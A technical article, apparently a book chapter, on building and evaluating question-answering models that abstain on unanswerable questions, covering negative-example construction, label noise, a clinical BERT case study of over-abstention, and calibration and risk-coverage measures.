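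A language model could write the questions instead. Davis mentions an early attempt from 2019, but Tran and colleagues point out that it needed many human-written training examples. General language models don't need these, but their labels are still unreliable. In *I Could've Asked That*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write almost 30,000 ordinary questions about news articles, Reddit posts and Yelp reviews. They then had GPT-4 attempt each question five times, and kept 756 that it had called unanswerable at least once. Three crowdworkers looked for an answer to each of these in the text, and the majority found one for about 70% of them.

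Zhao and colleagues deliberately used a loose test, one "unanswerable" out of five, because they were looking for confusing questions. Current models are also much better than GPT-4. Even so, a developer who trusted those labels would have trained a model to decline more than 500 answerable questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar automated review for a recent open model, although its questions have no accompanying text.

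### Collecting questions from people who have not seen the text

People who haven't read a document sometimes ask about things it doesn't cover, as physicians did when they wrote radiology questions from the referral alone. These questions are the most similar to those a system will receive in use. Collecting them can take no effort if a search engine already has them, but labeling them takes a lot of work because an annotator has to read the whole document to be sure it doesn't contain an answer.

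The share of questions that turn out to be unanswerable is also hard to predict. For NewsQA, crowdworkers saw a summary of a news article and wrote questions about the full text, and only 9.5% of the questions were unanswerable. In Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, about half are unanswerable.

In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) took 450 questions from Natural Questions that every annotator had called unanswerable and looked into why.

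| Why the question has no answer in the dataset | Share |
|---|---|
| Sound question, but no single paragraph on the page answers it | 51% |
| Question too vague, ambiguous or ill-formed | 38% |
| False premise | 3% |
| None: the page does contain an answer | 8% |

Only 3% have a false premise, whereas most unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 do. A model trained on that dataset therefore learns about unanswerable questions mostly from a kind that people who want an answer seldom ask.

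The 8% is the rate of labeling errors that remained even though the annotators were unanimous. In a similar dataset covering other languages, the rate ranged from 1% for Korean to 18% for Bengali. Asai and Choi found that these errors were more common when annotators had to skim a long document, which is a concern for labeling hospital records.

### How hard each kind is to recognize

Rajpurkar and colleagues compared three kinds of unanswerable question using three pre-BERT systems, keeping the articles and answerable questions the same. The scores are F1 over answerable and unanswerable questions together.

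| System | Passage swaps by TF-IDF | Questions edited by rule | Questions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocumentQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best system scored 15.4 points lower on human-written questions than on passage swaps, and 22 points lower than on rule-edited questions. Its score of 89.6 on the rule-edited questions was higher than the 85.8 it got on the original SQuAD test set, where every question is answerable, so it must have recognized nearly all of the rule-edited questions as unanswerable.

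In each column, the system was trained and tested on the same kind of question, so the comparison shows how easy each kind is to learn, but not whether learning one kind helps with another. The AGent study tested whether it does by training six models on each dataset and averaging their scores. For unanswerable questions, the score is the percentage on which the models abstained.

| Training data | SQuAD, answerable (F1) | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | AGent passage swaps | Natural Questions, answerable (F1) | Natural Questions, unanswerable |
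|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.6 | 79.2 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 60.6 |
| SQuAD with AGent swaps | 87.0 | 29.6 | 81.4 | 41.1 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA with AGent swaps | 59.1 | 46.1 | 87.6 | 24.1 | 84.2 |

Models trained on passage swaps gave false answers to 70% of the human-written near misses, and models trained on the human-written questions gave false answers to 51% of the passage swaps. Neither kind of training fully prepared models for the other kind of question.

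The bottom row shows how models do worse on unfamiliar text. HotpotQA is a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Models trained on it abstained on 84% of the unanswerable Google searches, but their F1 on the answerable ones was only 24. Some of that low score comes from the test itself. Tran and colleagues read samples of the supposedly answerable searches that two SQuAD-trained models had declined, and in more than half of them, the paragraph was not enough to answer the question.

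Spelling mistakes also affected the models differently. When Tran and colleagues misspelled up to four words in each answerable SQuAD question, the F1 of a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 86.1 to 56.8, while that of a model trained on AGent swaps fell from 88.6 to 34.5. They do not identify the cause. One possible explanation is that passage swaps teach a model to abstain when the question's key words are missing from the text, and a misspelled word is always missing. Clinical notes contain many misspellings and abbreviations, so their effect would be worth testing before a hospital uses a model trained on passage swaps.

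### What carries over to other texts

Random passages are especially poor training data. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained the language model T5-XL on answerable Google searches and on searches paired with random excerpts. They then had ChatGPT write harder excerpts. For the question of who plays King Joffrey, one excerpt praises the performance without naming the actor, and another describes the actor's life without mentioning the role.

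| Training data | Abstains, random excerpt | Abstains, excerpt about the question | Abstains, excerpt that mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with random excerpts | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model had learned only to recognize unrelated text, so testing it only on random excerpts would have hidden the failure. Adding human-written near misses fixed the failure almost completely, but these figures cover only unanswerable questions, so they don't show how many answerable ones the improved model declined.

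Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, got a much worse result from SQuAD 2.0. They trained a large BERT model on it and tested the model on simple questions about when or where an event in a single sentence took place. Some unanswerable questions had a plausible wrong answer in the sentence, such as "Where did John marry?" for "John was born in New York". Others, such as "When was John born?", were easier because the sentence had no candidate answer. The model abstained on only 20.8% of the questions with a plausible wrong answer and 28.5% of those without one. Its F1 on answerable questions was 62.4.

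The two results probably differ because of the rest of the training data. Abdumalikov and colleagues added SQuAD 2.0 to searches from the same source as their test questions, so their model had already trained on the kind of question it was tested on. Sulem and colleagues trained their model only on SQuAD. T5-XL is also a much larger model. If the training data explains the difference, borrowed near misses are useful when added to examples from the target setting but work poorly in place of them.

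Sulem and colleagues found that a second kind of data helps. They first trained BERT on MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. After further training on SQuAD 2.0, the model abstained on 46.4% of the near misses and 75.6% of the easier questions, and its F1 on answerable questions rose to 71.7. When they merged the "neither" label with "implies", abstention fell to 26.0% and 47.2%. Much of the benefit seems to come from pairs in which the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true.

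Training on near misses, even correctly labeled ones, can make a model abstain on questions it could answer. Much the same group that built AGent showed this in an earlier paper, *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023). When they trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 instead of the original SQuAD, its F1 on answerable questions fell from 88.4 to 78.4. When they made the same model always return a span, its F1 was 88.5, so the whole loss came from over-abstention. Two newer models lost 6.7 and 5.7 points and regained nearly all of them when made to always return a span.

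Training on near misses also made the models better at choosing spans. Tran and colleagues added a distracting sentence that resembled the question to each paragraph. When forced to answer, BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 69.6, against 63.8 for BERT trained on the original SQuAD. The advantage held on average on four of five other datasets. The ordinary test didn't show it because the models often abstained when they saw the distracting sentence.

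Tran and colleagues also tested adding a sentence that repeated much of the question but with "not" in front of an adjective. The answer was still in the paragraph, yet the three models switched from a correct answer to "no answer" on 38% to 45% of the questions. They seem to have judged whether a question was answerable from the one sentence that most resembled it. Clinical notes are full of negated statements such as "no chest pain", so a model that does this could decline many questions whose answers are in the notes.

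### When negatives are too easy

Easy negatives lead to false answers because the model never has to distinguish a passage that answers the question from one that only seems to. It can reach a low training loss by checking whether the question and the passage share a topic, a check that the white cell count in the hospital note passes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, tested whether adjusting the threshold after training is enough to fix this. They trained probes to predict answerability from the internal activity of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One set of probes was trained on unanswerable SQuAD questions with their passages, and the other on the same questions with the passages deleted, which makes the negatives about as easy as they can be. The researchers then recalibrated both sets on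 the same labeled examples.

AUROC measures the ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Compared with deleting the passages, keeping them raised Qwen's AUROC by 0.024, to 0.947, and Gemma's by 0.030, to 0.934. Moving a threshold cannot close this gap because it does not change the ranking. However, the gap is small, and deleting the passages sometimes worked slightly better with a different type of probe or a different layer of the network.

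A better ranking doesn't by itself reduce false answers. When Zhang and colleagues used the probes to decide which of the models' answers to keep, training with passages raised F1 by 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma. It also let through more false answers, because they had chosen the thresholds to maximize F1. A hospital more concerned about false answers would choose stricter thresholds.

### When negatives are mislabeled

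Training examples wrongly labeled "no answer" teach the model to decline answerable questions. Suppose *N* training examples look alike to the model, and a share *P* of them is truly unanswerable. Then *PN* examples are correctly labeled "no answer". If a share *e* of the other (1 − *P*)*N* examples, which are answerable, is given the same label by mistake, the total labeled "no answer" is *PN* + *e*(1 − *P*)*N*.

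The training loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share of labels, so a model that fits the data well learns

P′ = P + e(1 − P)

where it should have learned *P*. Suppose a question has a 0.45 probability of being unanswerable, and the system abstains when the probability is above one half. With clean labels, it answers. With *e* = 0.1, the learned probability is 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.505, and it declines.

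The same thing happens to every question whose true probability lies between (0.5 − *e*)/(1 − *e*) and 0.5. That range starts at 0.444 for *e* = 0.1 and at 0.375 for *e* = 0.2. Questions with probabilities near 0 or 1 stay on the same side of 0.5, so this harms the difficult ones.

Because *e* is the share of truly answerable examples that are labeled unanswerable, an audit of the negatives doesn't give it directly. If the 7% error rate in SQuAD 2.0 also holds for its training set, about 3,000 of the 43,498 negatives there are answerable. Adding the 86,821 examples labeled answerable gives roughly 90,000 truly answerable examples, so *e* is about 0.034, which is too small to explain BERT's loss of 10 points. In a dataset with equal numbers of both labels, *e* reaches 0.1 when about 11% of the negatives are wrong.

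If *e* is the same for all questions, the labeling errors raise every predicted probability that a question is unanswerable without changing the order, and a higher threshold corrects for them. For *e* = 0.1, the threshold should rise from 0.5 to 0.55. But errors are usually more common for some kinds of question than for others. Clinicians copy a diagnosis into note after note, so swapping one of a patient's notes for another will often mislabel questions about diagnoses. It will seldom mislabel questions about why a drug was stopped, because perhaps only one note explains that. Suppose *e* is 0.3 for diagnosis questions and zero for drug questions. The probability for a diagnosis question then rises from 0.30 to 0.51, while a drug question at 0.45 stays there. The model now wrongly ranks the diagnosis question as less answerable than the drug question, and no single threshold can correct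 the order.

Too many negatives can cause over-abstention even if every label is correct, since they raise *P* itself. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering model for banks, tried shares of negatives from 10% to 30% in steps of two points and found the best balance at 22%. With too few negatives, the model gave unsupported answers, and above 26% it declined far too many questions that its documents answered. The best share will differ for other data, but it is easy to test several in the same way.

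### Checks to run before training

Someone who knows the subject should read a random sample of the questions labeled unanswerable and check whether the text answers them. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 7 are mislabeled, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%, while 28 mislabeled out of 400 narrows the range to between 5% and 10%. Because errors cluster in certain types of question, the sample should include enough of each type to estimate each type's error rate separately.

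More than one person should read each example. In the AGent review, three experts worked independently, then read one another's reasons where they disagreed. The estimated error rate for the SQuAD pairs fell from 10% to 6%, so an estimate from a single reading could have been quite inaccurate. The organizers also mixed in 20 questions they knew were answerable, which kept the experts from assuming that every question was unanswerable.

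A baseline that uses only word overlap can test whether a dataset contains a shortcut. For each example, a program computes the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage, and a simple classifier predicts answerability from that number alone. If the classifier does well on examples it was not trained on, a large model can learn the same shortcut. Other crude baselines are also worth adding, such as one that uses only the lengths and one that uses only the question.

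Zhang and colleagues ran checks of this kind on two datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, simple text classifiers were right 51% to 54% of the time, averaged over the two labels, where guessing gives 50%. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, a classifier that saw only the number of words in the question and the passage reached 95%. Another that saw only the question had an AUROC of 0.982. A model could therefore score very well on RepLiQA without comparing the question with the passage.

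Natural questions contain such clues too. In Asai and Choi's tests, a model that saw only the question classified 72.7% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for always giving the more common label. One clue was the phrase "which of the following", which makes no sense without a list. However, a question-only baseline can't detect the fault in passage swaps, because the same questions appear with both labels, so the overlap baseline is needed there.

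The held-out test set should include near misses, where the text is related to the question but doesn't answer it. These should come from the texts the system will read, and a person should write or check each one. If the program that made the training negatives also makes the test questions, the model may pass by recognizing patterns in that program's output. The T5-XL model abstained on 98% of random excerpts but only 1% of related ones, so a test with only random excerpts would have missed its failure on related text.

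Each near miss should have an answerable counterpart that differs in one detail. For the hospital note, the unanswerable "What was her white cell count when she went home?" can be paired with "What was her white cell count on arrival?" A model that has learned to decline every question about white cell counts will get the first right and the second wrong.

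## Diagnosing a clinical model that declined too often

In 2020, Wen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described a BERT system that answered why-questions about clinical notes, such as why a doctor had prescribed a drug. It gave almost no false answers, but it failed to match the reference answer on about a third of the questions that the notes did answer, often because it abstained. Wen and colleagues attributed this to the unanswerable questions they used in training. Their results make that explanation doubtful, and several other parts of the training could also have been the cause.

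### The questions and the training

The answerable questions came from emrQA, a collection of more than 400,000 question-answer pairs about de-identified clinical notes. To build it, Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) collected questions from physicians and other medical experts and replaced the names of drugs, tests and conditions with placeholders, which gave them 680 templates. A program then filled the templates using annotations that experts had already made for the i2b2 challenges, a series of competitions in extracting information from medical text. If an annotator had linked a drug to the condition it treated, the program could generate a question about why the patient took the drug, with the condition as the answer.

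About 7.5% of the pairs are why-questions. Wen and colleagues kept those with exactly one answer and added a few they had annotated earlier, for 27,762 in all. They then used a program to generate 2,839 unanswerable questions. Neither the question's key concept nor its answer could appear in the note. For the note about the woman with pneumonia, this rule would allow "Why was the patient prescribed warfarin?" with the answer "atrial fibrillation", because the note mentions neither.

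Wen and colleagues used 250 notes for training, 90 for choosing the threshold and another 250 for testing. Five versions of the system ended with the same fine-tuning on clinical why-questions but differed in their earlier training. Some first trained on 1,833 why-questions from SQuAD 2.0. Others first learned clinical language by predicting hidden words, either in 1,474 i2b2 notes or in about 2 million hospital notes. The team then trained the best version for twice as long.

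| Extra training before the clinical why-questions | Answerable, exact match | Answerable, partial credit | Unanswerable, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 65.9% | 99.5% |
| SQuAD why-questions | 62.8% | 70.3% | 99.4% |
| 1,474 clinical notes | 63.1% | 69.2% | 99.7% |
| 2 million clinical notes | 66.6% | 72.0% | 99.4% |
| 2 million clinical notes and SQuAD why-questions | 67.2% | 73.5% | 99.5% |
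| The same, with fine-tuning twice as long | 67.9% | 73.7% | 99.9% |

Extra training helped the system find answers, but even the simplest version abstained on nearly every unanswerable question. The final model gave a false answer to one of the 1,169 unanswerable questions in the test set.

### The cardiologist's review of 100 misses

Wen and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions that emrQA treats as answerable but on which the final model scored zero, because it either abstained or returned a span with no words in common with the reference answer. A cardiologist on the team reviewed the questions.

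| Cardiologist's finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question is too vague | 6 |
| The text alone does not answer the question | 8 |
| The system's answer is as good as the reference answer | 6 |
| The system's answer is better than the reference answer | 12 |
| The system's answer is wrong | 18 |
| The system's answer and the reference answer are both wrong | 7 |
| The system abstained and had no good answer in reserve | 24 |
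| The system abstained and ranked the right answer second | 19 |

The vague questions include "why did the patient have removal?", which a program produced by putting "removal" into a template.

The next 18 misses were not really errors. In 6, the two answers were equally good. Sometimes the system had used a near-synonym, such as "bacteremia" for "sepsis", and sometimes the reference was incomplete. One patient took nitroglycerin for both shortness of breath and chest pain, but the reference listed only the first. In the other 12, the cardiologist preferred the system's answer. For a question about the antibiotic Flagyl, the system answered "aspiration pneumonia", while the reference gave "elevated white count", which is a sign of infection, not the infection itself.

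The 18 wrong answers show how shallow the system's reading could be. Asked why a patient was on a Lasix drip, it answered "diuresis", which is the drug's effect, instead of "decreased urine output", the reason for giving it. It also gave a side effect of Celebrex as the reason for prescribing the drug, apparently because the two appeared in the same sentence.

The system abstained in the last 43 cases. In 24 of them, its other candidate answers were also wrong, so answering would have produced an error. In the other 19, the right answer ranked second, behind "no answer". The number of abstentions could be as high as 57, because the review doesn't show how many of the 14 vague or unanswerable questions the system abstained on.

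These figures put a rough upper limit on the over-abstention rate, which Wen and colleagues don't report. Average partial credit was 73.7%, so at most 26.3% of the answerable questions scored zero. If 43% to 57% of those were abstentions, the clinical model declined at most 11% to 15% of the answerable questions. It ranked the right answer second for at most about 5% of them. BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost about 10 points of F1 to over-abstention, so the clinical model's over-abstention was not unusually bad.

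### Were the unanswerable questions noisy?

Wen and colleagues concluded from the over-abstention that "our heuristically constructed unanswerable instances were noisy". Noise could make a model abstain too often, since wrong "no answer" labels raise the probability it gives to "no answer". The gap between 99.9% accuracy on unanswerable questions and 67.9% on answerable ones also seems consistent with this explanation.

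But badly chosen spans also lower the score on answerable questions. In the cardiologist's sample, the system returned a span in 43 of the misses and clearly declined to answer in another 43. A large part of the gap is therefore unrelated to abstaining.

The rule for making the negatives also makes wrong labels unlikely. A note labeled as a negative could answer the question only if it used a different name for the key concept and different words for the answer. For example, "Zestril for HTN" explains why a patient takes lisinopril, but a search for "lisinopril" and "hypertension" would find neither. Clinical notes contain many such abbreviations and brand names, so this must happen sometimes, but probably not often.

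The test results support this, because the same program made the unanswerable test questions. If 5% of them, or 58, were really answerable, a system that returns a span for at least 85% of answerable questions should have returned one for about 50 of these. It returned only one span across all the unanswerable questions. This argument isn't conclusive, since mislabeled questions would tend to be those with unfamiliar names, which are harder than average.

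The negatives also made up only about 9% of the questions, too few to harm the model much. Even if every one had been mislabeled, they would have made the model abstain only where it was already close to undecided, unless the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of question.

Calling these negatives "noisy" is fair if the word means unrealistic. A model can recognize them by checking whether the drug's name is in the note, and training on such easy negatives usually leads to false answers on near misses. The test set had no near misses by design, so the 99.9% doesn't show how the system would respond to "Why does she take metformin?" when the note mentions metformin but gives no reason.

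*Effects of Information Masking in the Task-Specific Finetuning* (Moon, He and Fan, 2022) tested how much a system of this kind depends on such names by replacing the key concept with a dummy string in the training questions and notes. Replacing every occurrence lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but replacing 20% raised it by 1 or 2, probably because the model had to learn more from the surrounding words. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model abstained more or less.

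### Long notes in short windows

The way the system read long notes is a more likely cause of over-abstention. Wen and colleagues used windows of 128 tokens, including the question. In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) found that notes in the two main parts of emrQA average 889 to 1,063 tokens. If the question and special tokens take up 13 places, each window holds 115 tokens of the note, so a 1,000-token note needs at least nine windows.

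A typical set of 100 training questions has 91 answerable and 9 unanswerable questions, and produces 900 windows. If each answer falls in one window, 91 windows contain an answer and the other 809 are labeled "no answer". So 90% of the windows have that label, although only 9% of the questions are unanswerable. Of the 809 windows, only 81 come from the program-made unanswerable questions, and the other 728 come from questions that the note answers.

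Ordinary SQuAD training has almost none of these extra windows. In Hugging Face's *Question answering*, a tutorial on fine-tuning BERT, splitting 87,599 training examples into windows of up to 384 tokens gives 88,729 windows, just over 1% more. Alberti and colleagues worked with long pages and discarded most of the windows without answers. Wen and colleagues don't mention doing so.

Most of the 728 labels are correct, but they still make "no answer" a safe guess when the model is unsure. Some are wrong because the note gives the reason a second time. Keeping only questions with one answer doesn't prevent this if nobody annotated the second mention. Pampari and colleagues found that 6% of the emrQA questions they sampled had other valid answers missing from the dataset. At that rate, the 91 answerable questions would produce five or six mislabeled windows. The nine program-made negatives would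 add as many only if most of them were answerable.

Windows can't fully explain over-abstention in general, because BERT also abstains too often after training on SQuAD 2.0, where nearly every paragraph fits in one window. A third of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, and many of those closely resemble answerable ones. The Mayo Clinic system had few unanswerable questions, all of them easy, so the empty windows are a more likely cause of its over-abstention.

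### Faults in emrQA

The answerable questions also had problems. Yue and colleagues had two experts rate 50 answers from each of the two main parts of emrQA on a scale of 1 to 5. Answers in the part about relations between conditions, tests and treatments averaged 4.75, while those in the part about medications averaged only 3.92. When the experts marked the answers themselves, they chose the same words as emrQA for 92% of the relation questions and 26% of the medication questions.

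The 26% overstates the problem for Wen and colleagues. Yue and colleagues used the version of emrQA in which the answer is a whole line of the note, and many notes break sentences across lines. The reference answers quoted in the Mayo Clinic study are short phrases such as "decreased urine output", which avoid the line-break problem. Vague questions and missing answers affect both versions.

The system may reasonably abstain on a vague question because no span fits it well. Missing answers can also cause abstention, though less obviously. If some training examples give only one of two valid reasons, and others give only the other, the model learns to divide its probability between them. Suppose it gives "shortness of breath" 0.33, "chest pain" 0.31 and "no answer" 0.36. The two spans together have 64% of the probability, but "no answer" has more than either one, so with no margin the system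 abstains.

The cardiologist's review doesn't show how often this happened. Faulty test questions explain some of the misses, but faulty training questions could have contributed to any of the 43 abstentions.

The templates also limit what a test on emrQA can predict. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2023), a review of datasets in this field, describes emrQA's questions as not very realistic. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, a BERT model trained on clinical notes scored an F1 of 93 on emrQA's relation questions but only 60 on a set of 50 questions that medical experts asked about other notes.

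### The cut-off

The simplest explanation is that the threshold was too strict. A looser threshold could recover only the 19 cases in which the right answer came second. If the sample is representative, the whole test set had up to about 620 such questions, and answering them all correctly would have raised overall accuracy by as much as 4.6 points.

It is odd that tuning didn't achieve this. Under SQuAD's scoring, a wrong span on an answerable question scores zero, the same as abstaining. A looser threshold could therefore lower the score only by making the system answer unanswerable questions, and it had done that just once. Perhaps the best threshold for the 90 tuning notes was a poor fit for the test notes. Or perhaps "no answer" outscored the right span on answerable questions by as wide a margin as it outscored other spans on unanswerable ones. In that case, no threshold would have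 helped and the fault lay in the training. Wen and colleagues don't report the threshold or the scores, which would show which explanation is right.

Loosening the threshold would also have turned some of the 24 abstentions where the model had no good alternative answer into wrong answers, which a clinician might believe. SQuAD's scoring does not account for this risk.

### An experiment to separate the causes

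Four training runs would show whether the program-made negatives or the empty windows did more harm.

| | Keep all empty windows | Keep one in ten empty windows from answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the program-made negatives | Run 1 (the original) | Run 2 |
| Remove the program-made negatives | Run 3 | Run 4 |

Over-abstention should be lower in run 3 than in run 1 if the program-made negatives caused it, and lower in run 2 than in run 1 if the empty windows did. Run 4 shows whether the two effects are additive. Because each run will have its own best threshold, a fair comparison uses over-abstention rates at the same false-answer rate. Plotting both rates for run 1 at every threshold would also show how much a better threshold could have reduced over-abstention without retraining.

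All four runs need the same test set, which should include near misses among its unanswerable questions. Clinicians need to have checked which questions are answerable, or faults in emrQA would distort the results. To find out whether faulty training questions matter, the experimenters could repeat run 1 on a corrected subset. It wouldn't have to be large, because Yue and colleagues got about the same performance when they trained on 5% to 20% of the emrQA questions as when they trained on all of them.

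The final model took 64 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, so five repetitions of each run in the experiment would take less than a day. The repetitions matter because two runs with identical data can differ by chance.

### What the review leaves open

The cardiologist reviewed only questions that emrQA treats as answerable, so the review can't show whether the unanswerable ones were noisy. Reading 100 of the 2,839 program-generated questions would have tested the explanation directly.

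The review also left out the questions that the system was scored as getting right. A system trained on emrQA can learn the dataset's mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. The 12 cases in which the cardiologist preferred the system's answer therefore don't mean that its true accuracy was higher than reported. Nor can the 14% of misses that were vague or unanswerable be used as an estimate for the whole dataset, since the system is more likely to miss such questions.

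One reviewer's verdicts can't show where another doctor would disagree. Deciding whether a note explains a prescription clearly enough takes judgment, as does choosing between "aspiration pneumonia" and "elevated white count".

The sample of 100 misses is also small. Given sampling error alone, the true share of clear abstentions could be anywhere from about 33% to 53%, and the share of questions that the text didn't answer could be from 4% to 15%. The real uncertainty is probably greater because several of the misses may concern the same fact. The test set has about 50 answerable questions per note, and emrQA has an average of seven wordings for each type of question.

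### Harder negatives in the 2023 dataset

Sungrim Moon and Jungwei Fan, who both worked on the 2020 study, later joined other Mayo Clinic researchers in building a why-question dataset with more realistic unanswerable questions. In *Extractive Clinical Question-Answering With Multianswer and Multifocus Questions*, Moon, He and colleagues (2023) generated 96,939 questions about why patients were prescribed particular drugs. For the 46,278 unanswerable ones, the discharge summary mentions the drug but annotators had marked no reason for it, so a model can no longer abstain just because the drug's name is missing.

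The system was again a clinical version of BERT with 128-token windows and a tuned threshold. Its F1 was 0.93 on unanswerable questions, 0.54 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on questions with several. The model no longer abstained almost perfectly, as one would expect with harder negatives, but it was still far better at abstaining than at finding the reason.

These negatives could well be noisier than the earlier ones, because an annotator who overlooks a reason creates a wrong "no answer" label. Scores on answerable questions were also lower than in 2020, but this is not clear support for the original explanation, because the share of unanswerable questions had risen from 9% to 48% and the notes and scoring method were different. Moon and colleagues also don't report how many answerable questions the system declined.

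The new negatives may contain another shortcut. None of the five most common drugs in the unanswerable questions, which include aspirin and the laxative docusate, is among the five most common in the answerable ones. Moon and colleagues suggest that doctors leave out the reason for some drugs because it is obvious. A model could learn to abstain whenever it sees "docusate", even when the note gives a reason.

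Short windows also seldom separate a drug from its reason in the dataset. Both appear in the same sentence for 72% of the answerable questions, and in the same or neighboring sentences for 90%. If short windows cause over-abstention, the cause is more likely that so many of them are empty than that they cut off the evidence.

### The same pattern in stroke records

*Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (Lanz, Datseris and colleagues, 2026) found near-perfect abstention but poor extraction, even though clinicians had labeled the data. The study used 1,596 discharge summaries in six languages. Clinicians had filled in a stroke registry's form for each patient and marked the text that supported each entry. No text supported 115,203 of the 181,204 entries.

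The models were multilingual models related to BERT that processed the summaries in windows of 256 tokens. They identified almost every question that had no evidence. On questions with evidence, their F1 was only about 62%, and they extracted exactly the right text 45% of the time.

This pattern can therefore arise without program-made negatives. Long texts are a common factor, since the summaries averaged more than 2,000 words and most windows must have contained no answer. However, the form has the same questions for every patient, so a model can learn which entries rarely have evidence without reading the summary closely. The low scores on questions with evidence reflect wrong spans as well as abstentions.

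The signs of over-abstention are clearer in a model that Lanz and colleagues trained only on summaries in other languages. The table compares their best model's exact-match scores with the share of questions in the whole dataset that have no evidence, which is roughly the score a system would get by always abstaining.

| Language | Questions without evidence | Trained only on other languages | Trained on this language |
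|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 65.8% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Greek | 52.3% | 53.5% | 83.5% |
| English | 63.8% | 62.9% | 74.8% |
| Polish | 68.7% | 64.6% | 75.3% |
| Romanian | 63.6% | 61.3% | 74.3% |

The first two columns of figures are so close that the model probably abstained on nearly every question in an unfamiliar language. Language may not be the only reason, as Lanz and colleagues found large differences in how hospitals in each country write their summaries. A model moved from one hospital to another could have a milder form of the same problem.

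Missed evidence led to more wrong answers on the form, which a second model filled in using the extracted text. On questions with evidence, the second model was right 93.7% of the time when it received the clinicians' markings and 77.2% when it received the first model's spans. For Polish, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 64.1%. On questions without evidence, average accuracy fell by only about one point.

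### Finding the cause in another system

Someone whose own system declines too much can start with the checks that need no retraining.

1. Read a sample of the declined questions with at least one other person who knows the subject, and set aside those that the text doesn't answer. Abstaining on these was correct.
2. For the rest, look at the best span the system rejected. If it is usually right, the problem is in the decision to abstain. If it is usually wrong, the system can't find the answer, and making it abstain less will produce more errors.
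3. Using saved scores, calculate the over-abstention and false-answer rates at a range of thresholds. If a looser threshold recovers many right answers with few false ones, change it and check the result on new questions.
4. Give the system only the passage that contains the answer. If it now answers correctly, the trouble comes from the length of the text or the way the program combines windows.
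5. Compare the declined questions with the training data. Unfamiliar abbreviations, a new hospital or a different style of note may explain them.
6. Count the training windows labeled "no answer", not just the questions. Then read a sample of windows from both answerable and unanswerable questions to see how many labels are wrong.
7. Retrain with one change at a time, beginning with fewer empty windows if they greatly outnumber the others. Test each version on the same checked questions, including near misses, so that a drop in over-abstention doesn't hide a rise in false answers.

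## Reading the model's confidence and setting the threshold

A threshold works well only if the model's confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the developer wants to read the score as a probability, it also has to be calibrated. A model's scores can have either property without the other.

### Measuring calibration

The table shows ten answers from an invented system, sorted by confidence. In each row, the last two columns give the results if the system answers that question and every one above it, and declines the rest.

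| Confidence | Answer | Questions answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.96 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 50% | 0% |
| 0.94 | wrong | 60% | 17% |
| 0.93 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.91 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

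The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and N is the total. With ten equal-width bins, a common choice, all the answers in the table fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 94.5% but only 60% are right, so the ECE is 34.5 percentage points. A developer who required 90% confidence, hoping for at most one error in ten, would get four errors in ten.

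ECE can hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The ten answers score 0.34. A system that gave every answer 60% confidence would score better, at 0.24, even though it wouldn't rank the answers at all.

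### Measuring selective prediction

The invented system is badly calibrated, but its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly. The right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

Selective prediction depends only on the ranking. Researchers usually judge it with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the questions answered (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). The last two columns of the table give the points on such a curve. Researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better, or by the highest coverage that meets a target accuracy. The invented system can answer 70% of questions at 80% accuracy or better, but only 50% at 90%.

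The definition of an error also matters. *SURE-RAG* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers against retrieved passages, counts any answer that the passages don't support as an error, even if it is true. That is the better definition for patient records.

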